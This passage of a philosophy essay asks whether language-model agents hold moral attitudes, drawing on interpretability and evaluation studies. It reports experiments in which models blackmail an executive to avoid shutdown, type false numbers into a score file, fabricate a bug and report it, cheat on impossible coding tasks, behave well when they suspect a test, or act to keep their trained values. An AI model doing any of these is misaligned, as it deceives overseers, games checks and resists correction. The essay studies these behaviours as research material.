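Goldstein and Levinstein note that an agent's goals come from a user's prompt, so the desires we attribute to it may just repeat its instructions. But people also form intentions because they are told to, as when a clerk intends to write a report because her boss asked for one, and such an intention can have all of Bratman's marks. Besides, the manager's prompt asks for the false date, so the agent's refusal must come from somewhere else, such as its training or the company's standing instructions.

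The objection is stronger if it concerns how an agent's goals fit together. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that an agent's behaviour may come from competing dispositions that its training and various instructions have produced, with no clear order of priority. The useless key may be a small example of this. People's motives have mixed origins too, but forming an intention is one way people settle which motive to act on.

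Shanahan and his colleagues describe a chatbot's conversation as role play. On this view, the agent might be playing an honest assistant as an actor plays an honest clerk, and an actor need not share his character's disapproval. This would explain why a new prompt can bring out a character with quite different aims. The comparison is weaker in that an actor has plans of his own, whereas there may be no other planner behind the agent's role. The record the agent acts on is also real. If the role reliably governs what the agent does to the record, playing it may amount to having a plan for as long as the role lasts. It then matters how easily the manager could talk the agent into another role.

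### Stevenson's dispositions

On the reduced version of Stevenson's account, a being is against false records if it tends to act against them in a way that depends on its beliefs. The grid experiments suggest that language-model agents can have such dispositions, because their moves depended on the goal and apparently also on the model's rough map of the grid. Coding agents also seem to have them during longer tasks. So some agents can reasonably be said to have attitudes in Stevenson's broad sense, if we leave out the tendency to feel.

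Whether a particular agent is against falsifying records depends on how consistently it refuses to do so across situations. An agent that refuses only in some conversations has a weaker or narrower disposition than its words suggest, as does a clerk who is honest only when she has slept well.

### Plans for situations that never arise

Gibbard's theory requires plans for situations the planner will never face, such as being the manager. The rhyming experiments show that models plan in a modest sense, and coding agents write out plans and follow them. But these plans are all for tasks the model is already doing, so they are not evidence that models have the contingency plans Gibbard's theory requires.

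A model can easily write an account of what it would do if it were the manager, but the account may be a prediction rather than a plan. If we ask for a story about a manager who dreads a fine, the model may have him enter the false date because people in his position often do. The model could predict this and, without contradiction, plan to enter the true date if it were in his position.

Experimenters could test for such plans indirectly by asking an agent what it would do if it found a forged signature, then putting one in its files in a later session. If its conduct matched its answers across many cases, even where it predicted that most people would act differently, this would be some evidence that it had plans for situations it had not yet faced. Its plans for being the manager might then be of the same kind, though nobody could check them by making it the manager.

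An agent without memory could still have such plans. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish the standing representations that a model's weights would store from those that become active when it responds to a prompt. A contingency plan might similarly consist of a standing tendency to reach the same decision whenever the case comes up. Many people who have a plan for a fire in their building have not thought about it for years, and their plan consists mostly of what they are ready to do. This example is a reply to the objection that such a tendency is only a readiness to make a plan.

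### Whether conflicting plans exclude each other

The agent's plan to enter the true date should be inconsistent with a plan to enter the false one. The rhyming experiments do not show that plans exclude each other in this way, because a line has only one last word and would end in only one of the rhymes even if the two plans merely competed. Williams observes that the unused word can still influence the line, which suggests that the plans merely compete. The useless key likewise attracted the agent without replacing its goal. In these respects the states are more like desires than intentions, and they are better evidence that models have preferences than that models have the attitude of being for.

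This does not show that models cannot have the attitude of being for. Schroeder says that being for two incompatible things is inconsistent, not that it never happens, and people do sometimes have inconsistent intentions. But Williams points out that people feel a rational pressure against such combinations, which tends to keep them from forming. A model would show something similar if it corrected a conflict after discovering it. Suppose the agent plans to correct every misspelled name in the files and also to leave the inspector's log exactly as it is, and then finds a misspelled name in the log. It treats the plans as incompatible if it revises one of them, but not if it simply acts on whichever instruction it read last. Coding agents revise their plans when a test fails, but a failed test shows that a plan does not work rather than that it conflicts with another plan.

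Being for must also combine with "not". Because Schroeder treats factual beliefs as states of being for, research on how models represent negated sentences is relevant. Friedman and Duede describe an early probe for truth that worked on affirmative sentences but failed on negated ones. Bürger and others later found two patterns, one that tracks truth in general and one that also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. Models therefore seem to represent the truth of negated sentences, although not in the simplest way.

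For moral judgments, we would need evidence that being for *not* blaming someone is a different state in the model from having no view about blame. Researchers could adapt a method from an online post, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, in which a probe is trained to predict a model's choices among 10,000 tasks from its activations. If the model prefers mathematics, the probe might succeed just by detecting that a task is mathematical. The post proposes changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks, and checking whether the probe's readings change too. To study blame, researchers could tell an agent that blaming people makes them hide their mistakes, and check whether its internal state changes along with its willingness to blame the manager.

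## Whether language models accept norms and endorse their own attitudes

A being can make plans without telling anyone, but on Gibbard's 1990 account it accepts a norm only if it also speaks up for that norm. Language models talk readily about morality, so it is easy to find out which norms they profess, but harder to find out whether what they say is related to what they do.

### Three checks for norm acceptance

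To find out whether the AI agent accepts a norm against falsifying records, we could check for each part of Gibbard's account:

- Guidance. The agent leaves the true date alone whether the manager asks it to "backdate" the record or to "tidy up the dates". It also corrects false dates that it comes across by itself.
- Avowal. In open discussion, the agent defends the norm and tries to be consistent. If a clerk points out that it rounds off times in the maintenance log, it stops or explains why rounding is different.
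- Common cause. Whatever makes the agent defend the norm also keeps it from entering the false date.

A common cause is the easiest explanation to overlook. Suppose developers train an agent on essays about honesty, and separately train it to reject any request containing the word "backdate". The agent condemns false records and refuses a manager's request to backdate one, but neither causes the other. If the developers undid the training on "backdate", the agent would enter the false date and still condemn false records.

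Ordinary conversations seldom test the norms a language model professes. Anthropic studied more than 300,000 conversations with its model Claude, and according to IBM's *The AI ethics illusion*, the model strongly resisted the user in only about 3% of them. Researchers therefore have to create conflicts to test those norms.

### What models say and what they do

Most of the research concerns what models say. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models. Researchers scored the models' verdicts on moral cases in all but one paper and also asked for reasons in 33, but only two papers tested a model in a situation that changed as it acted. Snoswell and colleagues add that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it behaves accordingly.

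In 2024, Nunes and others found a mismatch between the abstract values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed and the judgments they gave about concrete cases. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the values explained at most 10% of the variation in the judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Both models are now long out of date.

A newer test, Philosophy Bench, comes closer to measuring conduct. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes its 100 everyday dilemmas. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 went along with 24% of the requests that would violate a duty. The benchmark sets duties against good outcomes, and breaking a duty may sometimes be justified, so this figure is not simply a failure rate. Claude differed most from other models on honesty, where Anthropic's published principles for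 it set a higher standard than most people do. To that extent, its conduct fits the norms its developers say they want it to have.

OpenAI's GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes, but they largely avoided moral language and relied heavily on what the user wanted. A model like this might leave the inspection record alone without avowing any norm against falsifying it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its approach the most when its standing instructions told it to favour duties or outcomes. If an instruction can replace a norm so easily, the model may be obeying the instruction rather than accepting the norm. (Three models scored the answers by majority vote, and Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were two of them, so the scores partly reflect the models' own moral views.)

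A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports Anthropic research using a tool called the Jacobian lens. The lens lists the words that a model's internal state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later, on average across many texts. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered an executive's affair and his plan to shut the assistant down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71% of them its written reasoning mentioned that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that figure fell to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still usually refused, often on moral grounds. So its good conduct depended partly, but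 apparently not mainly, on recognising the test.

The same researchers examined a case much like the manager's request. An auditor asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and the model typed better numbers into the score file instead of improving the system. As it did so, the lens showed the word "manipulation". This representation did not stop the model, which may have represented the fact that people would call its action manipulation but not been against it.

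### One state behind the words and the conduct

The best evidence for a common cause comes from a training experiment in the same paper. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks to ask questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They had the model write answers based on Anthropic's principles, then trained it to give such answers without seeing the principles. They did not train it to do the tasks differently. If the states that shape what a model would say also shape what it does, this training should improve its conduct even when nobody asks the question.

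One test used 27 records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and then planted one to report. The researchers put Haiku in the agent's place and asked for a short progress summary. They scored each summary from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the internal patterns for 176 words connected with ethics and reflection, the trained model's average rose to 0.22. Removing the same patterns from the untrained model left its average at 0.25.

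In the second test, the model's instructions gave it a professional role and a hidden order to deceive, for example by exaggerating legal risks to increase a lawyer's fees. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because the model more often refused and told the user about the order. Removing the patterns raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48, so part of this effect did not depend on the training.

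This resembles Gibbard's normative governance, since what the model was ready to say affected what it did. But the conduct in both tests consisted of written answers, so a norm about honest speech might explain all of it. We would also want to know whether removing the patterns stops the model from defending honesty when asked. If it still defended honesty while writing dishonest summaries, its defense of honesty and its conduct would have partly separate causes.

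Other evidence suggests that a model's explanation of a decision can differ from the reasoning that led to it. MINT Lab describes a 2025 study by Samway and others of more than 50 models and 640 versions of the trolley problem, in which one must choose whom a runaway trolley will hit. The models appealed more to duties when reasoning before a decision and more to outcomes when explaining it afterwards. If the agent did the same, its explanation of why it refused to backdate the record would be poor evidence of the norm that had guided it.

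### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others published a roadmap in *Nature* for evaluating the moral competence of language models. One difficulty they identify, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* compares such a model to a student who gets an exam answer right by copying from a neighbour.

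Joshua May, who co-wrote the roadmap, explains the distinction behind the problem in a UAB Reporter article (2026). Moral performance means producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence means producing them *because of* the morally relevant considerations. Researchers can test for competence by changing one detail of a case at a time. A competent model should judge a lie that helps to organise a surprise party differently from other lies, but its judgment should not depend on whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

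The roadmap also recommends testing models on unfamiliar cases that look like familiar ones. In one, a father donates sperm to help his son have a child. A model that condemns this as incest is probably reacting to associated words. In a similar test for the agent, a clerk would ask it to enter an inspection that took place last Tuesday under that day's date. This is "backdating" only in a harmless sense, because the date is true, so an agent that refused would be objecting to the word.

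Models often fail tests of this kind. May and his co-authors mention research in which models gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether it was multiple-choice or asked for a short open answer. Snoswell and colleagues point out that most published tests are also too easy, because they present the morally relevant facts with little other detail.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also worked with Hendy and Yanik Guyot on a test that scored not just models' verdicts but whether they identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them, gave suitable reasons and noticed when they needed more information. MINT Lab reports that in one experiment, which used standard cases, models generally did better than people without training in ethics, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four of the five measures. The other experiment used new cases that buried the relevant facts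 among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. Several models did significantly worse than people on these, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much worse at identifying the relevant features than it had been on the standard cases.

Newer models may do better, but the agent would need this ability. The manager is unlikely to point out that a request raises a moral issue. He might include the false date in a list of forty corrections. If the agent objects only when someone draws attention to the issue, its norm guides little of its work.

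May does not think current systems have moral competence. That doesn't settle whether any of them accept norms, since people can accept a norm, such as honesty, and defend it badly. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend judging each capacity separately instead of inferring a whole human-like mind from good performance. Verdicts that change with the wording count more against acceptance than weak arguments do, because they suggest that something other than the professed norm is guiding the model.

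Most current models easily meet the requirement of avowal, though this is weak evidence of acceptance in systems that learned from human moral talk. Some partly meet the requirement of guidance. After its reflection training, Haiku comes closest to meeting all three requirements, for a norm of honesty in what it writes. It seems to partly accept that norm. Other models may only be in the grip of norms that they would also defend, as many clerks are when they follow office rules.

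### Knowing one's own attitudes

On Blackburn's account, valuing something requires more than accepting norms. A being that values accurate records also wants to keep caring about them, so it must be able to represent its own concern. It is hard to tell from conversation whether a model can do this, since it could have learned from people how to talk about an inner life.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by giving models thoughts he had chosen. He told each model that he might do this, steered it with the pattern for a word such as "dust", and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly. The best models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the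 most effective setting. In 100 trials without an injection, neither claimed to notice one.

Adding the patterns did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so it was not just becoming more agreeable. But when Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without more specific prompting, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected thought. Lindsey stresses that the ability is highly unreliable and that models may invent the details they add.

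Another experiment tested how models judge whether they meant what they said. Lindsey asked a model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called it an accident. If he had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations before the answer, it more often claimed that it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason. Adding the pattern afterwards did not have this effect. So a model's answer about whether it meant something depends on its earlier internal state as well as the text. The agent might similarly be able to distinguish its own refusal from one that somebody else had typed for it.

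The workspace experiments help explain which states a model can report. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they swapped the internal pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then divided the model's representations of various things into the part that the lens detects, typically 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the small part put the new answer among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

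Models also use the small part to reason. When it is suppressed, they can still write fluently but have trouble with more complex reasoning. A state in this part could therefore shape both what the agent says about false records and how it decides what to do with them. But the agent may also have tendencies outside this part. If so, it might object to backdating even if it sincerely says it doesn't.

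### Taking sides about one's own attitudes

Noticing an attitude is different from being for or against it. A smoker can notice a craving without minding it. Similarly, the models in Lindsey's study noticed thoughts without showing that they wanted to keep or lose them.

One of the workspace experiments comes closer. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The bridge still appeared in the lens, and the word "damn" appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the version of the model before post-training. The word never appeared when the model was told to think about the bridge. The model may have been registering its failure to control its thoughts, but the researchers call this reading speculative, because the instruction alone might have produced the word. Even if the reading is correct, the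 user set the standard that the model failed to meet.

In another experiment, they found out which of two outcomes the model preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then began its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, but the model did not voice the objection. In 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option they had given it. When they began its answer with a factual error, or with an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preference, it argued for that only 3% of the time. The model stood by the facts much more firmly than by its own preferences. (These were questions on which reasonable people differ, so it might defend a preference for accurate records more firmly.)

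Some evidence also bears on whether a model regards certain attitudes as its own. The words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the lens at the start of Sonnet 4.5's turn when it played another character, but not when it spoke as Claude. This suggests that the model does not treat the default assistant as just one more role, though the words could also be absent because the model is playing a role without recognizing it as one.

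In some experiments, models have also acted to keep the values that training gave them. This resembles Blackburn's clerk, who refuses a pill that would make him indifferent to false records, but an agent that cares only about accurate records would also have a reason to refuse, since it would let more errors through if indifferent. To distinguish the two, we could assure the agent that a reliable colleague will take over all the records, then propose to make it indifferent. If it still objected, that would be better evidence that it wanted to keep its concern.

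### The staircase and the five features

The table applies this evidence to Blackburn's account and to Björnsson and McPherson's five features of a typical judgment that something is wrong.

| Account | What a judge has | In current models |
|---|---|---|
| Blackburn | A preference for accurate records | Probably present in some |
| Blackburn | Hostility to false records | Partly present |
| Blackburn | A wish that others share the hostility | Untested |
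| Blackburn | Hostility to people who do not share it | Untested |
| Blackburn | A concern to keep one's own concern | Some signs, open to other explanations |
| Björnsson and McPherson | Aversion | Partly present |
| Björnsson and McPherson | Personal-level acceptance | Mixed evidence |
| Björnsson and McPherson | Engagement | Present in what models say |
| Björnsson and McPherson | Distinctive grounds | Present, but unreliable when models must find the grounds themselves |
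| Björnsson and McPherson | Social hostility | Practical part untested |

Haiku showed something like hostility to other people's deception when it told users about the hidden orders to deceive them. But models that refuse to deceive in one setting may falsify a score in another, so the hostility is inconsistent at best.

Sonnet's unspoken "BUT" looks more like an impression than personal-level acceptance, since the model then argued for the other side. Its refusals to commit blackmail look more like acceptance, because it gave moral reasons and acted on them.

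Language models readily give reasons for others to agree with them, which is most of what engagement requires. But they may argue only to answer the question, so this does not show that they want anyone to share their attitude. Experimenters could check whether an agent keeps trying to persuade a manager to share its attitude after he has withdrawn his request only because he fears an audit.

Researchers could test for social hostility by checking whether the agent trusts or helps the deputy less because the deputy is indifferent, rather than because it is likely to make mistakes. Developers train assistants to be helpful and polite to nearly everyone, which may discourage such hostility or merely hide it. The practical part of hostility does not depend on whether anything in a model works the way anger does.

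## Whether language models have states that work as emotions

Björnsson and McPherson's typical judge is disposed to feel hostile to a wrongdoer as well as to act against him, and Ayer, Stevenson and Gibbard all give feelings some part in moral judgment. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, provides the fullest evidence on whether a language model has anything that functions like such feelings. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for patterns in the model's activations for 171 emotion concepts, including "angry", "guilty", "resentful" and "disgusted", and then steered the model with some of these patterns to see what changed.

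### How the researchers found the patterns

The researchers first had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. In one story for "guilty", a man who skipped a structural inspection and falsified the paperwork watches an honest colleague take over the building.

The researchers then ran the stories back through the model, recorded its activations and calculated a pattern for each emotion. For guilt, the calculation was roughly:

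pattern for guilt = average activation in the guilt stories − average activation across all the emotions

The researchers also subtracted components that vary in unemotional text. A pattern found this way might still respond only to emotional words, so they tested it on prompts that differed in a single number. When a user says he has taken Tylenol for back pain, the pattern for "afraid" grows stronger as the dose rises to a dangerous level.

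Similar emotions had similar patterns. The two main dimensions along which the patterns vary correlate with people's ratings of how pleasant emotions are (0.81) and how intense they are (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this surprising, because a simple model of word meanings might show the same structure.

### What steering changed

In one experiment, the model made 4,032 choices between two activities from a list of 64, and the researchers used these choices to give each activity a rating like a chess player's. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data in tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. The model tended to prefer activities whose descriptions activated the "blissful" pattern (r = 0.71) and to avoid those whose descriptions activated the "hostile" pattern (r = −0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read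 about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303.

These patterns do not fully explain why the model avoids fraud. Before post-training, it ranked helping to defraud the elderly above boring work, and afterwards it ranked fraud far below boring work. But the fraud description activated the "hostile" pattern about as much before post-training as after, so something else must account for most of the change in ranking.

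The researchers also tested how steering affected the model's behaviour. In a version of the email-assistant test, an early Sonnet 4.5 used the executive's affair to blackmail him in 22% of runs. Slight steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering away from "calm" raised it to 66%. Steering away from "desperate" or towards "calm" reduced it to zero. In another test, the model faced seven programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. Steering towards "desperate" sometimes made the model cheat without any sign of emotion in its written reasoning, so a model's tone does not reliably show which patterns are active.

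Steering away from "nervous" made blackmail more common too, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. In one run it argued that the blackmail was ethically justified. This somewhat supports the view that moral judgment depends on emotion, since weakening an emotion pattern seems to have changed the model's moral verdict. But nervousness is not a moral emotion, and the model also refrained from blackmail when the researchers made it calmer.

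### Anger, guilt, resentment and disgust

Among the emotions that expressivists usually name, the results are clearest for anger. A user asked the model for ways to "maximize engagement" with a game among young, lower-income players who were already spending heavily on its chance-based features. The "angry" pattern was active while the model reasoned about the harm to these players, weaker when it refused, and weaker still when it offered other help. The pattern also appeared during training when the model refused to design features that would addict children. This looks like indignation because the harm was to other people, not to the model.

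However, the pattern may merely accompany these refusals. To find out whether it helps cause them, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the model complied. The pattern can affect conduct, since steering with it made the model harsher towards users, and a small amount of steering increased blackmail. With a large amount, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage over the executive.

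When users insulted the model, it usually answered calmly and the "angry" pattern stayed inactive. A different pattern appeared, which the researchers call "anger deflection" and which marks anger that one would expect in the situation but that the speaker does not express. Steering with this pattern had little or no effect on blackmail, which suggests that it is not suppressed anger, since suppressed anger should have made some difference. The pattern did not appear when users described injustices, such as a building inspector taking bribes to approve unsafe construction that later collapsed and killed 47 people.

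The evidence about guilt is weaker. The "guilty" pattern makes words such as "conscience" and "shame" more likely. It was active in response to a user who had forgotten his mother's birthday, and while the model wrote a monologue for a fictional AI that had developed its own goals. The model had done nothing wrong in either case. When the researchers used a guilt pattern taken from dialogues to steer the model's reply to a simple greeting, the model began to confess that it should have disclosed something earlier. It had nothing to confess, so this shows only that the pattern can produce guilty talk.

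A more suggestive result links guilt to other people's anger. In dialogues, the model's pattern for "the other speaker is angry" resembles its patterns for being sorry, guilty and docile itself. The similarity is about 0.33 to 0.36, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Steering the model with the pattern for the other speaker's anger made it apologise. People often feel guilty when someone is angry with them, but a nervous employee may also apologise to an angry boss without having done anything wrong. A better test would be whether the "guilty" pattern appears after the model cheats on a task, and whether strengthening it makes the model admit the cheating and repair the work.

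Much less is known about resentment and disgust. The "resentful" pattern clusters with "angry" and "indignant". The "disgusted" pattern clusters with fear, although earlier work by Zhang and Zhong, which Sofroniew and colleagues discuss, found that anger and disgust overlap. The study doesn't single out a trigger or an effect on conduct for either pattern. It therefore shows that the model can represent resentment and disgust, but not that the model has states that work as those emotions do.

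### How long a pattern lasts and whose emotion it marks

The patterns in Sonnet mostly follow the emotion that matters for the words it is reading or about to write, whereas a clerk who is angry with the manager may stay angry while she does other work. When Claude writes a story, for example, the patterns follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers.

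The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. It picked the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue, compared with about 7% for random guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting state may still exist in a form these methods miss.

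The model can also recover an emotion from earlier in the text. If a passage describes one person as calm and another as angry, mentioning either person again reactivates the pattern for that person's emotion. Anger that seems to last through a conversation may therefore be the same emotion retrieved many times. It could still count as an attitude. On the occurrent reading of Ayer, a feeling is required only at the moment of judgment, and Stevenson's attitudes are dispositions that can be inactive for long periods. An agent that became angry whenever false records came up could have such a disposition without being angry in between.

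A more serious problem is that the patterns are not specific to the assistant. The model has one set of patterns for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another for those of the other party. When the researchers replaced the human and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they found much the same patterns. So if a probe detects anger in the agent's activations, we still need to know whether the anger is the agent's, the manager's, or a fictional character's.

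Where a pattern appears in the conversation helps to answer this. In a test with eight prompts, the patterns at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before the model's reply (r = 0.11), but the patterns just before the reply predicted the emotions in it (r = 0.87). For example, "calm" was almost absent while the model read a wildly excited message, but active while it wrote a measured answer.

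Using the same pattern for oneself and for others does not rule out having an emotion of one's own. Kauppinen's bystander simulates anger with the same system that produces her own, but only her own anger moves her to act. We could apply a similar test to the agent. If a pattern changes only the lines the agent writes for an angry clerk in a story, the anger is the clerk's. The anger is more plausibly the agent's if the pattern changes what the agent does with the inspection record.

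### Representing an emotion and having one

One objection is that a model can represent an emotion without having it, just as a novelist can work out what a furious clerk would do without being furious herself. Sofroniew and colleagues took their patterns from stories about characters, and they describe the patterns as representations of emotion *concepts*. The model may represent its character as desperate and then act as a desperate character would. On this objection, the study shows that the model has learned a great deal about emotions, but not that it has any.

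A functionalist can reply that what matters is a state's function, whatever it represents and however the model acquired it. The novelist's idea of fury changes what she writes but doesn't make her shout at her family, whereas Sonnet's "desperate" pattern changed which program it submitted. The pattern also seems to have affected what the model did before anyone strengthened it, since steering away from it eliminated the blackmail that had occurred in 22% of runs. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect how he behaves. As with plans, the comparison supports the functionalist if the role governs what the agent does to the record.

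This reply is strongest for desperation. In the programming tests, the pattern rose with repeated failure, pushed the model towards cheating and fell after the cheating worked. Desperation in people has similar causes and effects. The anger pattern has plausible triggers and some effects, but nobody has yet shown that it causes the refusals it accompanies. For resentment, the functionalist has almost no evidence.

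Research on other models supports part of this picture. According to Sofroniew and colleagues, Wang and others identified neurons and attention heads (the parts of a model that draw on earlier words) involved in emotional expression, and changed the emotional content of a model's output by intervening on them. Zou and others found that steering with emotion patterns could change how often a model refused requests. Soligo and others studied expressions of distress in Google's Gemma and Gemini models and proposed further training to reduce them. So models other than Claude also have internal states that shape emotional language, and such states can affect refusals. None of this work confirms the results on blackmail and cheating, which still come only from one group's experiments with one company's model.

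Goldenberg thinks the results only partly support the comparison with human emotion, and he doubts that Claude's patterns reorganise its processing as an animal's emotions do. Strong anger steering made the model stop planning strategically and lash out, but this may have happened because strong steering can impair a model. With enough steering, Sonnet lost track of the activity it was supposed to describe. To answer Goldenberg's doubt, we would need to see similar disruption when anger arises without steering.

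Goldenberg also points out that a human emotion has no uniform signature in the brain, whereas the study found a consistent pattern for each emotion in Claude. This difference matters less to a functionalist, who allows different mechanisms to do the same job. A functionalist can therefore agree with the Luo Lab at Stanford that it is debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains. The lack of a body is a bigger problem, because some theorists think that emotions fundamentally result from bodily states. On their view, a language model has no emotions, however much it acts like an emotional person. A functionalist can answer that the model fills the rest of the role, and that the bodily part matters little for moral judgment.

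Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person experiencing emotion and that the model's emotion concepts help to cause, whether or not the model feels anything. The functionalist reply doesn't establish that the model feels anything either, unless one also thinks that playing the role of an emotion is enough for feeling it.

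### What follows for Ayer's feelings

If Sonnet feels nothing, then on the occurrent reading of Ayer it did not disapprove of the gambling request, however active its "angry" pattern was, and nothing in the study is a reason to think otherwise.

An expressivist could amend the account to require only a state with the typical causes and effects of the feeling. The gambling case would then be a good candidate for moral disapproval, because the pattern was active while the model considered the harm and objected to it. But researchers would still have to show that the pattern helped produce the objection. They would also have to distinguish disapproval from other anger, such as a sports fan's.

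The amended account has the same problem with calm judges as the original. Suppose that on Monday the agent refuses to backdate the record while the "angry" pattern is active, and on Tuesday it refuses an identical request for the same reasons while the pattern is inactive. On the amended account, it makes a moral judgment only on Monday. That is as hard to believe as the claim that the calm historian makes no judgment about the massacre.

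### What follows for guilt and resentment

Gibbard's norms for guilt and resentment should govern the feelings of the person making a moral judgment, where she has them. To meet this condition without felt emotion, a model would need one state that responds to its own wrongdoing and moves it to make amends, and another that responds to wrongdoing by others. Both states would also have to respond to discussion of whether they are warranted.

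Current evidence does not show that Sonnet has the first of these states. Its guilt pattern produces confessions and resembles its response to an angry person, but the study does not show that the pattern depends on what the model has done. The anger pattern is a better candidate for the second state, because resentment is a kind of anger and the pattern appeared when someone proposed to exploit other people, but it is unknown whether norms govern this pattern.

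Researchers could test this by arguing with the model. Because the Tylenol prompts show that emotion patterns respond to facts, they would have to keep the facts of the gambling case fixed and argue only that adults are entitled to lose their own money. If the model accepted the argument and its anger was weaker in similar cases later in the conversation, the norm would seem to govern the anger. If it agreed but the anger stayed the same, it would resemble a person who knows that his resentment over the cake is unreasonable but still feels it.

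### Whether these systems are affectless

The study does not address whether current language models feel anything, so it gives no reason to doubt that they are affectless in the weak sense.

Sonnet 4.5 is probably not affectless in the strong sense, though, because its desperation has recognisable causes, pushes it towards drastic action and subsides when the pressure passes. Someone who sets the standard as high as Goldenberg does could still call it affectless in that sense. But we can no longer safely assume that a language model lacks states that work as emotions just because it feels nothing.

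The answer may also differ from one emotion to another. A model could have a state that works as desperation and none that works as guilt, just as a person can be fearful but incapable of remorse. Expressivists who think moral judgment involves guilt or indignation need evidence about those emotions in particular, and evidence of functional desperation is not enough.
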